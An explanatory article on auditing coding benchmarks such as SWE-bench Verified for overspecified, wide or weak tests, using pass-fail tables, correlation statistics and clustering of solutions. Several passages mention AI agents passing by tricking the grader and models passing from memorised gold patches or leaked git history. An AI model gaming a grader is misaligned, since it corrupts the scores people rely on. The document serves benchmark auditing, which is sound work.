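# Finding wrong tests in coding benchmarks by comparing many models' solutions

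## How coding benchmarks grade solutions, and how the grading can be wrong

A coding benchmark is a fixed collection of programming tasks that researchers and AI companies use to measure how well language models write software. The model writes a solution to each task, and a script runs tests on the solution and marks it right or wrong. The model's score is the share of tasks it got right. Nobody reads the code, which makes it practical to repeat the grading for every new model. But it also means that when a faulty test fails a correct solution or passes a wrong one, the error is included in the score, and readers can't detect it from the final percentage.

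One way to find such mistakes is to compare the behavior of many models' solutions to the same task. Understanding why this helps requires knowing what a task contains and where its tests come from.

### The parts of a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks, from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers store code and discuss changes to it. Each task comes from a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers either merge into the code or reject. They started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), changed the project's test files, and passed further checks.

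The *specification* is the full description the model gets of what to build or fix. In SWE-bench, this is the text of the issue, which averages 195 words. The model also gets the repository, which contains all the project's code as it stood just before the developers' change, about 3,000 files on average. The model outputs a patch, a file that lists lines to add and remove. The benchmark's reference solution, or *gold patch*, is the developers' change without the test files. The model doesn't get the gold patch or the tests.

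Jimenez and colleagues sorted the tests by running the pull request's test files first on the old code and then with the gold patch applied. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are the *evaluation tests*, which SWE-bench labels FAIL_TO_PASS, and they check whether the fix works. Tests that passed both times are the *regression tests*, labeled PASS_TO_PASS, and they check that the fix broke nothing else.

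Grading repeats the procedure with the model's patch. The script resets the repository to its old state, installs the software, adds the test files, applies the patch, runs the tests and reads the log. The model has resolved the task only if every evaluation test and every regression test passes, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that an almost complete repair therefore scores the same as no valid patch.

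The median task has 51 regression tests, but 60% of tasks have only one evaluation test to check the fix itself.

Function-level benchmarks pose a simpler problem. HumanEval, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021, gives the model the name, arguments and description of one short function. The tests call that function and compare the results with expected outputs. Such tests can still be too few, or wrong, but they check the function described. In SWE-bench, by contrast, a user wrote the issue to get a bug fixed, and a developer wrote the tests to confirm a particular fix. Those tests can check anything in the codebase, including the wording of a warning or the name of an internal helper, even if the issue doesn't mention it.

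### The kinds of flaw

An *overspecified test* checks for a detail that the specification leaves open, so some correct solutions fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue for task scikit-learn-14520 reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument. The evaluation test requires a deprecation warning whose exact wording the developers settled in a discussion that the model cannot read.

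Jimenez and colleagues tried to prevent one form of this flaw by dropping tasks whose tests hit an import or attribute error on the old code. Such an error suggests that the tests use a name introduced by the gold patch. Some of these tasks still get through the filter. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. The issue for pylint-4551 is a request for Python type hints to appear in diagrams, but the tests import a helper, `get_annotation`, that isn't named in the issue.

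Other tests check behaviour that the task description doesn't mention. Developers often fix several things in one pull request, and the tests then cover all of them. The description of sympy-18199, a task from an algebra library, covers only a missing zero root in one function, but the gold patch and the tests also deal with other issues. A model that fixes only the missing root can therefore fail the tests.

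In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for these two flaws, with three developers per task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might fail valid solutions and 38.3% for issue texts that were too vague. Both figures are probably too high, because one severe label out of three was enough to flag a task, and OpenAI itself called the filter likely overzealous. The two flaws also overlap, since when a test requires a detail that the issue leaves open, one reviewer may blame the test and another the issue. OpenAI kept 500 of the tasks, which form SWE-bench Verified.

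A test can also contain a *wrong expected value*, one that contradicts the specification. *SpecGuard* (2026) gives the example of a deliberately corrupted test for django-11848, a task about two-digit years in web date headers. The corruption changes the expected seconds of one date from 37 to 38, so every correct date parser fails the test.

A *weak test suite* lets wrong solutions pass. In django-14122, the task is to keep a model's default ordering fields out of the GROUP BY clause of a database query. Gerek and colleagues describe a submitted patch that removed the whole mechanism for adding ordering fields to the clause, so the clause also lost the fields that a programmer had explicitly requested. The only evaluation test uses the default ordering, and the patch passed it along with all the regression tests.

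The gold patch may itself be wrong, and tests derived from it can contain the same error. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example. Suppose a function must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged, but the reference implementation sorts the original in place. Tests based on that implementation's behavior can require the original to be sorted too, so a correct solution may fail.

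Finally, the environment can be broken. OpenAI found that SWE-bench's software setups were sometimes so hard to reproduce that tests failed regardless of the patch. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released a new grading script that runs each task in a container, an isolated copy of the software the task needs.

### One overspecified test in detail: django-16667

Django is a framework for building websites, and its SelectDateWidget lets a visitor enter a date as a separate year, month and day. Slak reported in *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError* that a visitor could crash a page by submitting the year 1234567821345678. Python cannot build a date from a number that large and raises an OverflowError, which the widget did not catch. The ticket includes a form that reproduces the crash and identifies the line responsible. Neither the description nor the comments mention what the widget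 should return instead.

The widget already handled other impossible dates by catching the error and returning the submitted values as a string. The obvious fix is to make the same handler catch OverflowError too, so that Slak's request would produce "1234567821345678-1-1". The gold patch instead returns the fixed string "0-0-0", and the evaluation test accepts only that string, which is why *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) uses the task as an example of overspecification.

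Gerek and colleagues examined the patches that fifteen systems had submitted for the task. Thirteen extended the existing handler, and none of the fifteen resolved the task.

The ticket doesn't mention a preference for zeros, though the gold patch's choice is defensible, since echoing an absurd number back is not obviously good design. A developer who follows the widget's own convention has still stopped the crash that Slak reported. On that reading, the thirteen failures are evidence about the test much more than about the models.

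### Two error rates

The flaws produce two kinds of grading error. A *false rejection* is a correct solution that the tests fail, and a *false acceptance* is a wrong solution that they pass. For a given task and a given set of solutions, the rates are:

*r* = (correct solutions that fail the tests) / (all correct solutions)

*a* = (wrong solutions that pass the tests) / (all wrong solutions)

Perfect tests would have *r* = *a* = 0. Both rates depend on which solutions people or models write. On django-16667, *r* is close to 1 for the models' patches, but it would be 0 for a group of programmers who all returned "0-0-0".

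Nobody can compute either rate from benchmark results, because both denominators require solutions already known to be right or wrong, and the benchmark records only whether each one passed. Write *c* for the share of solutions that are correct. The share that pass is then

*p* = *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*a*

This is one equation with three unknowns. If 40% of solutions pass, it could be that 40% are correct and the tests make no mistakes. It could also be that 80% are correct and the tests reject half of the correct solutions (*c* = 0.8, *r* = 0.5, *a* = 0), or that 20% are correct and the tests also accept a quarter of the wrong ones (*c* = 0.2, *r* = 0, *a* = 0.25). A leaderboard would show the same number in all three cases. To tell them apart, somebody has to judge the solutions by some means other than the tests.

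Many published figures have a different denominator from *a*, which is the share of wrong patches that the tests accept. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides a formal specification for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, stating the required behaviour precisely enough for a computer to check code against it. It reports that about a quarter of the patches by the model Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test were still flawed, which is a share of passing patches. This figure can be roughly converted to *a*. The model resolved 85% of tasks when it worked unaided, so if a quarter of those patches were wrong, about 21 patches in every 100 passed and were wrong. If the 15 that failed were all wrong too, the tests accepted 21 of 36 wrong patches, so *a* was nearly 60%. It would be higher if some of the 15 were correct. Errors in the formal specifications, which AI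 agents wrote with the gold patch and the tests in view, would also affect this estimate.

The two errors also differ in how easy they are to prove. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a single wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is weak. A failing patch doesn't prove that a test is wrong, since the patch itself may be wrong. To show that the patch is right, a reviewer has to compare it with an informally worded issue, and reviewers can disagree about what the issue requires.

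### Why the gold patch cannot vouch for its own tests

Jimenez and colleagues admitted a task only after running its tests on the old code and again with the gold patch, and only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This shows that the software installs, that the unrepaired code fails the tests, and that at least one program can pass them. It doesn't show that the tests are correct. The evaluation tests are defined as the ones that the gold patch turned from failing to passing, so the gold patch will pass them unless the environment changes.

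The check runs the tests on the gold patch and on the old code. If the gold patch is correct, its pass shows that the tests don't reject every correct solution, so *r* is below 1. The old code's failure shows that they don't accept every wrong solution, so *a* is also below 1. Neither bound is very useful. The tests for django-16667 pass the check because the gold patch returns "0-0-0". The tests for django-14122 never try explicit ordering, but they pass too, because the gold patch handles it properly and the gap doesn't affect its result. When the gold patch is wrong and the tests share its mistake, the patch still passes.

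Rerunning the gold patch is still a sensible first step in an audit because it can expose a broken environment and some wrong expected values. In the corrupted date test, for example, a correct gold patch produces 37 and fails.

| Flaw | Grading error | Does rerunning the gold patch expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overspecified test | False rejection | No |
| Test of behaviour nobody asked for | False rejection | No, since the gold patch includes that behaviour |
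| Wrong expected value | Mainly false rejection | Only if the gold patch produces the right value |
| Weak test suite | False acceptance | No |
| Wrong gold patch | Either or both | Not if the tests share its mistake |
| Broken environment | False rejection | Usually, if the auditor uses the same setup as the grader |

Other solutions to the same task give an auditor something to compare the gold patch with. The auditor collects a *solution pool*, many solutions from several models or several runs, and looks at how they behave as well as whether they pass. If independently written solutions all behave alike and all fail, the test may require something that isn't in the specification. The same may be true if a solution fails even though a careful reviewer judges it correct. If two solutions both pass but give different results on some permitted input, the tests don't check that difference,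 and one of the solutions may be wrong. Each pattern can also appear when nothing is wrong with the tests, because models can share a misreading of the issue, a reviewer can miss a bug, and a specification can allow two behaviours. Somebody therefore still has to check any task that these patterns make suspect.

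## Tasks that nearly every model fails

The easiest evidence to get about a benchmark's tasks is a table of existing results. Each row is a model, each column is a task, and each cell is 1 if the model's solution passed the tests and 0 if it failed. The maintainers of SWE-bench publish task-by-task results for the runs on their leaderboard, so anyone can build this table for SWE-bench Verified without running a model. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) built it from 166 runs on all 500 tasks. A run pairs a model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and prompts. The best run resolved 79.2% of the tasks, and 27 tasks had a 0 in every row.

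The table itself can be wrong. Bulut dropped two more runs because their result files were broken. One of them, a Gemini 3 Pro run, had a published score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as unresolved. Tasks that a run never attempted also appear as 0s. An auditor should therefore recompute each row's score and compare it with the published one before looking for suspicious columns.

### Hard or broken?

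A task that every model fails is suspicious because the same models have passed many similar tasks. An overspecified test can fail all of them, however good they are. But the results look the same when the task is too hard for every model.

If the tests accept no wrong solutions (*a* = 0), the formula in the previous section gives a pass rate of *p* = *c*(1 − *r*). This is zero if no solution is correct (*c* = 0) or if the tests reject every correct solution (*r* = 1). Running more models gives a better estimate of *p*, but it doesn't determine *c* and *r* separately.

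Universal failure is stronger evidence of an error in a multiple-choice benchmark than in a coding benchmark. A model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question still picks the right option some of the time, whereas a model that can't solve a coding task almost always fails it, so a coding task that every model fails may simply be too hard. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) ran 114 models on about 21,000 questions with two or four options. On 27 questions, none of the 108 general-purpose models agreed with the official answer. Land and Bikel checked all 27 by hand and judged 22 to be mislabeled and the other 5 to have no clearly better answer.

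There is also evidence that many of the tasks that coding models fail together are just difficult. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the ten best runs on SWE-bench Verified as of July 2026. All ten solved 285 tasks, and none solved 51. Before any of these systems existed, human annotators had estimated how long each task would take. They expected 49% of the tasks that all ten solved to take under 15 minutes, compared with only 14% of the tasks that none solved. They expected a third of the unsolved tasks to take more than an hour. Liu and colleagues conclude that defects in the tasks are probably not the main reason the best systems fail together.

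That seems right for the group as a whole, but any single task could still have wrong tests. Harder tasks may also be more likely to have flawed tests, since a larger change gives the tests more unstated details to check. Annotators thought 14% of the unsolved tasks, or about seven, were quick, and an auditor could sensibly start with those.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports the best-known audit of failed coding tasks. OpenAI ran its model o3 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. This criterion is looser than universal failure because it includes tasks that o3 solved in some runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every issue a reviewer raised.

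They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is 82 tasks:

- 49 tasks (35.5%) had overspecified tests, which OpenAI calls narrow tests, like the one in pylint-4551 that imports `get_annotation`.
- 26 tasks (18.8%) had wide tests, which check features that the description doesn't mention, as in sympy-18199.
- 7 tasks (5.1%) had other problems.

The other 56 tasks may just have been hard for o3. All 138 had passed OpenAI's 2024 screening, so the three reviewers assigned to each task, who had no evidence from strong models' failures, missed many flawed tasks.

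The audit did not cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, so it can't show how much more common flaws are among failed tasks than among the rest. The 82 flawed tasks it found are a minimum for the whole benchmark.

If 82 of the 500 tasks have tests that reject correct work, the other 418 make up 83.6% of the benchmark, and a model that scores higher than that must be passing some of the flawed tests. The highest published score was 80.9% when OpenAI wrote, but Claude Opus 4.8 has since resolved 85%, or about 425 tasks, in the experiment by Ma and colleagues described above. At least seven of those tasks are flawed by OpenAI's count. The real number is probably higher, because this minimum assumes that the model solved every sound task.

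An auditor who checks only the tasks that every run failed would miss at least two thirds of OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks. In Bulut's table, 27 tasks have no pass. Even if all 27 are among the 82, at least one run passed each of the other 55.

### How a model can pass a test that rejects correct work

An overspecified test still accepts any solution that happens to match its unstated requirement, and a model might match it by guessing. OpenAI accepts that some models might think of creating a helper called `get_annotation`. Even unlikely guesses turn up in a large table. If each run independently had a 2% chance of matching the required detail, the chance of at least one match in 166 runs would be more than 95%.

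A model can also infer the requirement from the surrounding code. On sympy-18199, for example, a model might read the whole function and fix its other faults too, which would satisfy the wide tests. Inference works only where the developers made a predictable choice, which they didn't on django-16667.

The third possibility is that a model learned the developers' fix during training, since SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories. OpenAI suspected this when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the specification doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

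OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to try to elicit details that could only have come from training. All three reproduced the gold patch or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did both for django-11099, a task about username validation, when the prompt gave little more than the task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the gold patches and could have leaked hints, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks.

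This is good evidence that the models remember parts of the benchmark, but weaker evidence that memory explains any particular pass, because a model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out. The `edit_only` case comes closest to showing that a model passed from memory, because the tests required the exact detail the model recalled. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited too.

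Memorization can hide a flawed test from an audit based on pass-fail results. If old models fail an overspecified test and new models pass it because they have memorized the gold patch, the results look the same as those for a sound, difficult task that models have recently become able to solve.

### Other studies of consistently failed tasks

*Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari et al., 2025) gave six models one attempt at each of 865 tasks from four benchmarks in which a model writes a single function. All six failed the same 114 tasks: 1 of 164 in HumanEval, 2 of 378 in MBPP, 35 of 175 in LiveCodeBench and 76 of 148 in the hard subset of BigCodeBench.

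If models fail these tasks because the tasks are hard, we might expect the reference solutions to be more complex. Sharifloo and colleagues found that they were in LiveCodeBench, which consists of competition problems, but found no significant relationship between complexity and failure in BigCodeBench. They read the failed BigCodeBench solutions and found that many of the failures came from vague descriptions combined with strict tests. For example, models had to write a table to a file without being told which column names the tests expected.

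Other failures came from errors in the models' solutions. One HumanEval task asks whether a string of square brackets contains a nested pair. All six models mistook it for the familiar exercise of checking whether brackets balance. Agreement among models therefore doesn't guarantee that they are right. Sharifloo and colleagues don't say how many of the 114 tasks were flawed.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL-BenchMT*, do give a count for benchmarks in which models write code that describes digital circuits. They ran several models on six sets of tasks and collected the tasks that every model failed. For each task, an AI agent compared a failed solution with the reference code, then checked the solution against the task description. If the solution matched the description, the agent looked for a conflict between the description and the tests. Human engineers verified the results.

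The six sets contain 99 tasks that every model failed, and the engineers confirmed flaws in 47 of them. Some descriptions left out the name that the tests required for the circuit's main module. GPT-4o's correct design failed for this reason, because it used `TopLevel` instead of `TopModule`. Other descriptions didn't mention that a stored value had to start at zero.

Among the tasks that every model failed, the proportion that were flawed varied a lot. In one VerilogEval set, every model failed the same 13 of 143 tasks, and 11 of the 13 were flawed. In one part of the CVDP benchmark, every model failed the same 28 of 77 tasks, and only 5 of the 28 were flawed. This makes sense if better models gradually solve the sound tasks and the flawed ones remain. Universal failure should then become stronger evidence of a flaw as models improve, at least where they haven't memorized the answers. But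 the other four sets don't follow this pattern neatly, and six sets are too few to establish it.

The most careful attempt to separate hard tasks from broken ones concerns Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined 639 tasks from the development of its third version. On 125 of them, no ordinary attempt had passed. They put these through a series of checks and gave each task the first label that applied:

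1. The reference solution fails, so the task is broken (14 tasks).
2. Technical failures of the environment account for at least half of the failed attempts (8 tasks).
3. There is firm evidence that an agent can pass by tricking the grader (4 tasks).
4. The reference solution passed every time somebody ran it, so the task is a candidate for being truly unsolved (78 tasks).
5. The evidence is insufficient (21 tasks).

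Two tasks both have a pass rate of 0%, but for different reasons. On `iron-codex`, agents failed all 33 attempts, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens (word fragments), although the reference solution works. On `pipeline-tied-weights`, all 18 attempts crashed before the agent could do any real work.

| Study | How the tasks were selected | Tasks | Found flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | 138 | 82 (59%) |
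| Wang and colleagues | Every model failed | 99 | 47 (47%) |
| Lue Chee Lip and colleagues | No ordinary attempt passed | 125 | 26 (21%), and 21 undecided |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that reject correct solutions. The Terminal-Bench checks mostly test whether the reference solution works, and as Lue Chee Lip and colleagues acknowledge, that doesn't show that the grader would accept other valid solutions. They had only one reference run for 53 of their 78 candidates. The true share of flawed tasks in their sample could therefore be well above 21%.

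### Tasks that strong models fail and weak models pass

Counting failures ignores which models failed. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use this information. Their starting point is that leaderboards rank models by average score. If that score really contains everything the results reveal about a model's ability, they show, then each model has a single ability *θ*, each task has a single difficulty *z*, and the model's chance of passing the task is

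*P*(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *z*))

This is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. Under it, a stronger model has a better chance of passing every task. The chances of passing any two tasks therefore rise together from weaker to stronger models, so the covariance between two columns of the table can't be negative except through random noise. A column that covaries negatively with the others suggests that the task is faulty. This reasoning requires only that the chances rise together, not that they follow the exact Rasch formula. That matters because Bulut found that a more flexible model fits the SWE-bench Verified results better than the Rasch model does.

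Truong and colleagues compute three statistics for each task. The *inter-item correlation* compares two tasks at a time. For tasks *j* and *k*, let *n*₁₁ be the number of models that pass both, *n*₀₀ the number that fail both, *n*₁₀ the number that pass only *j*, and *n*₀₁ the number that pass only *k*. With *M* models, the covariance is

Cov(*j*, *k*) = (*n*₁₁*n*₀₀ − *n*₁₀*n*₀₁) / *M*²

Each task's value is its average tetrachoric correlation with all the other tasks. Under this measure, a model is treated as passing a task when a hidden, normally distributed score exceeds a cutoff, and the tetrachoric correlation is the estimated correlation between two tasks' hidden scores. It has the same sign as the covariance between the tasks' pass/fail results.

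The *scalability coefficient* adds up the covariances and compares the total with what chance would produce:

*Z*(*j*) = √(*M* − 1) × Σ Cov(*j*, *k*) / √(Σ Var(*j*) Var(*k*))

Both sums run over every task *k* other than *j*. The factor √(*M* − 1) is the same for all tasks, so it doesn't affect their order.

The *item-total correlation* compares a task's column with the models' total scores *S*:

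*r*(*j*) = Cov(*j*, *S*) / (SD(*j*) × SD(*S*))

where SD is the standard deviation. (This *r* is a correlation and has nothing to do with the false-rejection rate.)

Here is an invented example with six models, from the strongest (A) to the weakest (F), and six tasks.

| Model | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
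| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Item-total correlation | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.75 | undefined | |
| Scalability coefficient | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.25 | 1.15 | −3.18 | undefined | |

T4 and T5 have the same pass rate, two models out of six, but the two strongest models pass T4 while the two weakest pass T5. No model passes both T5 and T3, two pass only T5, three pass only T3, and one fails both, so the covariance of T5 and T3 is (0 × 1 − 2 × 3)/36, or about −0.17. T5's covariances with the other three ordinary tasks are also negative, so T5 stands out on all three statistics.

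The statistics are undefined for T6, which every model fails. Every entry in its column is the same, so the formulas divide zero by zero. An auditor who relies on these statistics has to list separately the tasks that every model fails.

A grading rule can produce a column like T5 by penalizing careful work. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gives prices as $0.25 and $0.50. The grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so models that followed the question's notation failed. But the strong models can also be at fault. On a BigCodeBench task about scanning a range of network addresses, Sharifloo and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two special addresses, as programmers conventionally do. The weaker Llama-3.3-70B scanned every address, as the description asked, and passed. The tests were strict but arguably consistent with the specification.

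Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in each of nine benchmarks by tetrachoric correlation and gave reviewers the 50 most suspicious from each. In the best case, 42 of the 50 were invalid, a precision of 84%. Precision was lower on the other benchmarks, and none of the nine tests coding. Earlier researchers had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid. Each of the three statistics missed some of those 88, and they flagged different sets of questions.

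*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) compares many such statistics by the probability that a randomly chosen bad question ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A useless statistic would score 0.5. On three AI benchmarks, the tetrachoric correlation, the scalability coefficient and a close relative of the item-total correlation scored between 0.77 and 0.87. The paper's new statistic did clearly better than those three on one benchmark and about the same on the other two. A question's estimated difficulty alone scored only 0.67 to 0.76, so knowing which models failed helps. The ordinary average correlation between columns scored 0.87 to 0.89 and is probably good enough for pass-fail data.

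The number of models also matters. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organizations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Land and Bikel tested a related statistic and found that 98% of the 100 most suspicious questions were mislabeled when they used all 114 models, 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven. These figures are approximate because another AI model supplied most of the labels behind them. The SWE-bench Verified table has 166 runs, but many share a model or a scaffold, so it contains fewer than 166 independent results.

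### What pass-fail results leave out

A score of 0 doesn't show why a solution failed. The solution might have a bug, use a different name for a helper, or have run in a broken environment. Hardy and colleagues describe their scores as a way to decide what people should review first, and don't try to identify the cause. Even a strongly negative correlation is ambiguous. Land and Bikel's method flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts had validated. On those six, weak models seemed to answer almost at random, while strong models agreed on a plausible answer that differed from the experts'. The response data would look the same whether the experts were wrong or the strong models were misled.

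Pass rates are no better at identifying the type of flaw. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also studied proposed Terminal-Bench tasks that were never added to the benchmark. Tasks that reviewers rejected as ambiguous had an average pass rate of 17%, and those rejected for broken or unpredictable setups averaged 18%. Tasks rejected because agents could trick the grader averaged 41%, which wouldn't look unusual in a table of results.

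Weak test suites are the biggest problem this method misses. If every model passes a task, its column contains only 1s, so its correlations are undefined, as they are for T6. If only the stronger models pass, the correlations are positive and the task looks healthy, even if the passing solutions are wrong. The ten best runs on SWE-bench Verified all pass the same 285 tasks, and the table doesn't show how many of those passing solutions are correct. On django-14122, the patch that discarded the programmer's explicit ordering gets the same 1 as a correct patch, so an auditor has to compare the two programs' behavior to tell them apart.

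## Collecting solutions and grouping them by what they do

An auditor collects a solution pool for each task, runs every solution on the same inputs, and groups the ones that behave alike into *behavioral clusters*. Most of the methods come from research on code generation, where the aim is to pick the best of many solutions without seeing the hidden tests. Researchers there can discard solutions that look bad, but an auditor has to keep more of them because a failed solution may be evidence that the tests are wrong.

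### Building the pool

Published submissions are the cheapest source of solutions. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) lists several studies that used patches and logs from the SWE-bench leaderboards, including one that examined 251 patches from a single submission. But the auditor can't choose the prompts or the number of attempts, and can't be sure what the models could see. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) cites a bug report showing that SWE-bench repositories leaked their later git history, where a model could find the gold patch.

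Solutions collected from earlier work also need retesting. In *Test-based Patch Clustering for Automatically-Generated Patches Assessment*, Martinez, Kechagia and colleagues (2022) gathered 1,910 published patches for bugs in Java projects that had supposedly passed the projects' own tests. When they reran those tests, no patch passed for some of the bugs, and only one passed for each of 11 others.

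New runs cost money, but the auditor controls the conditions. Song starts each run with a new conversation and a clean copy of the repository, deletes the later history, and gives the model only the issue text. The pool can also be much larger than one taken from the leaderboard. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 patches from 23 models in seven families for *SWEPatchTest*, a benchmark of how well models write tests. The patches cover 619 repository tasks, with an average of 133 patches per task.

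Few audits need that many solutions. If a share *q* of attempts shows a particular behavior, the chance that none of *n* independent attempts shows it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a behavior found in 10% of attempts, that chance is 28% with 12 solutions and 0.5% with 50. A dozen solutions will usually include the common behaviors but not the rare ones.

The formula assumes independent attempts, and repeated runs of one model may not be independent. Song ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each of nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On django-11451 and django-11099, the five patches for each task were byte-identical, so an auditor should count them as one solution. Using several model families helps, though different families can share mistakes too. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) drew 50 programs per task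 from each of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. They report that the persistent errors generally came from one model repeating the same misreading of a task, and that the two models tended to disagree in such cases.

### What to discard

Empty patches and patches that don't apply to the code have no behavior to compare. In Song's experiment, only 18 of the 45 patches applied. The auditor can drop the rest with little loss, but should note how many there were for each task, since a cluster of five means less if 40 other attempts produced nothing usable.

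If a solution raises an error on some input, that error is part of its behavior. But if a run fails because the container ran out of memory or a package wouldn't install, the failure isn't evidence about the solution. The auditor should rerun the solution and drop it only if the problem persists.

In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) measured the effect of ignoring this distinction. They had three Gemini models write 50 solutions to each problem in two function-level benchmarks, then compared rules for picking one solution. One rule threw out every solution that raised an error on any generated input and picked from the largest group of the rest. It picked a correct solution for 39% to 77% of the problems, depending on the model and benchmark. A rule that counted errors as part of a solution's behavior picked a correct solution for 91% to 99%. The first rule can throw out correct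 solutions because generated inputs sometimes fall outside what the problem intends, and a correct program may reasonably raise an error on them.

Lu and colleagues remove near-duplicate patches to save computing time. They reduce each patch to its added and deleted lines, compare these as overlapping strings of three to five characters, and drop any patch whose similarity to one already kept is at least 0.9. If more than 128 passing or 128 failing patches remain for a task, they keep the 128 in that group that differ most from one another.

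This filter has two disadvantages for an audit. Cluster sizes no longer show how often models produce each behavior, and solutions with similar text can behave differently. Ravuri and Amarasinghe point out that changing `<` to `<=` can turn a correct program into a wrong one. In a long patch, such a change barely affects the similarity score, so the filter could drop the only solution with a different boundary. It is safer to merge only exact copies, run one of them, and record how many there were.

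Copies of the gold patch, the merged fix, need separate treatment because, like the gold patch itself, they can't show that the tests are fair. On django-11451, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the gold patch in all five runs, in under six seconds each and without first analyzing the problem. The auditor should keep one labeled gold patch in the pool and leave copies out of the counts. But a model can also arrive at a one-line fix independently, and excluding that solution discards real agreement. When many patches match the gold patch, the auditor can count the clusters both with and without them.

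An auditor shouldn't use the hidden tests to decide which solutions to keep, because those tests are what the audit is checking. The auditor should record whether each solution passes, but not treat that result as proof of whether the solution is correct. Lu and colleagues do label a patch correct if it passes the official tests, which suits their purpose because they had first removed tasks with doubtful tests.

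### Why programs can't simply be checked for equivalence

Ideally, each cluster would contain *functionally equivalent* solutions. Two programs with behavior *f*₁ and *f*₂ are functionally equivalent if

*f*₁(*x*) = *f*₂(*x*) for every permitted input *x*.

No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. If one could, we could use it to tell whether any program *P* finishes, by comparing a program that immediately returns 0 with one that runs *P* and then returns 0. These two are equivalent exactly when *P* finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it finishes. Ravuri and Amarasinghe note that even for programs that always finish, deciding equivalence is coNP-hard, which means that every known general method can take impractically long.

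In practice, auditors compare programs on a finite set of inputs. One permitted input on which two programs differ proves that they aren't equivalent, but no number of agreements proves that they are. If two programs differ on a share *δ* of the inputs that a generator produces, the chance that *m* independent inputs all miss the difference is

(1 − *δ*)^*m*.

If two programs give different outputs on a fraction *δ* = 1% of generated inputs, 100 random inputs miss the difference 37% of the time, and 500 miss it less than 1% of the time. But *δ* depends on the generator. If the programs differ only on the empty list and the generator never produces one, then *δ* = 0 and generating more inputs won't reveal the difference.

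### A working procedure

For a task that asks for a single function, the procedure has five steps:

1. Generate inputs that the specification permits. Mark any whose correct result it leaves open.
2. Run every solution on every input, each time in a fresh process with a time limit.
3. Record the returned value, the type of error, or a timeout.
4. Put solutions with identical records in the same cluster.
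5. For each cluster, look for a new input on which its members differ. If one turns up, run all the solutions on it and regroup.

The choice of inputs matters most. Jiang and colleagues ask a model for ten kinds of input, such as "a sorted list with duplicates", and then for five concrete examples of each. They compared these inputs with those from three other sources, using the same solutions each time. With one of the Gemini models, they picked a correct solution for about 97% of the problems using these inputs, compared with 95% using inputs that a model listed directly, 89% using random inputs, and 86% using only the examples in the problem description. These figures measure how well the inputs help to pick a correct solution, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the inputs separate clusters.

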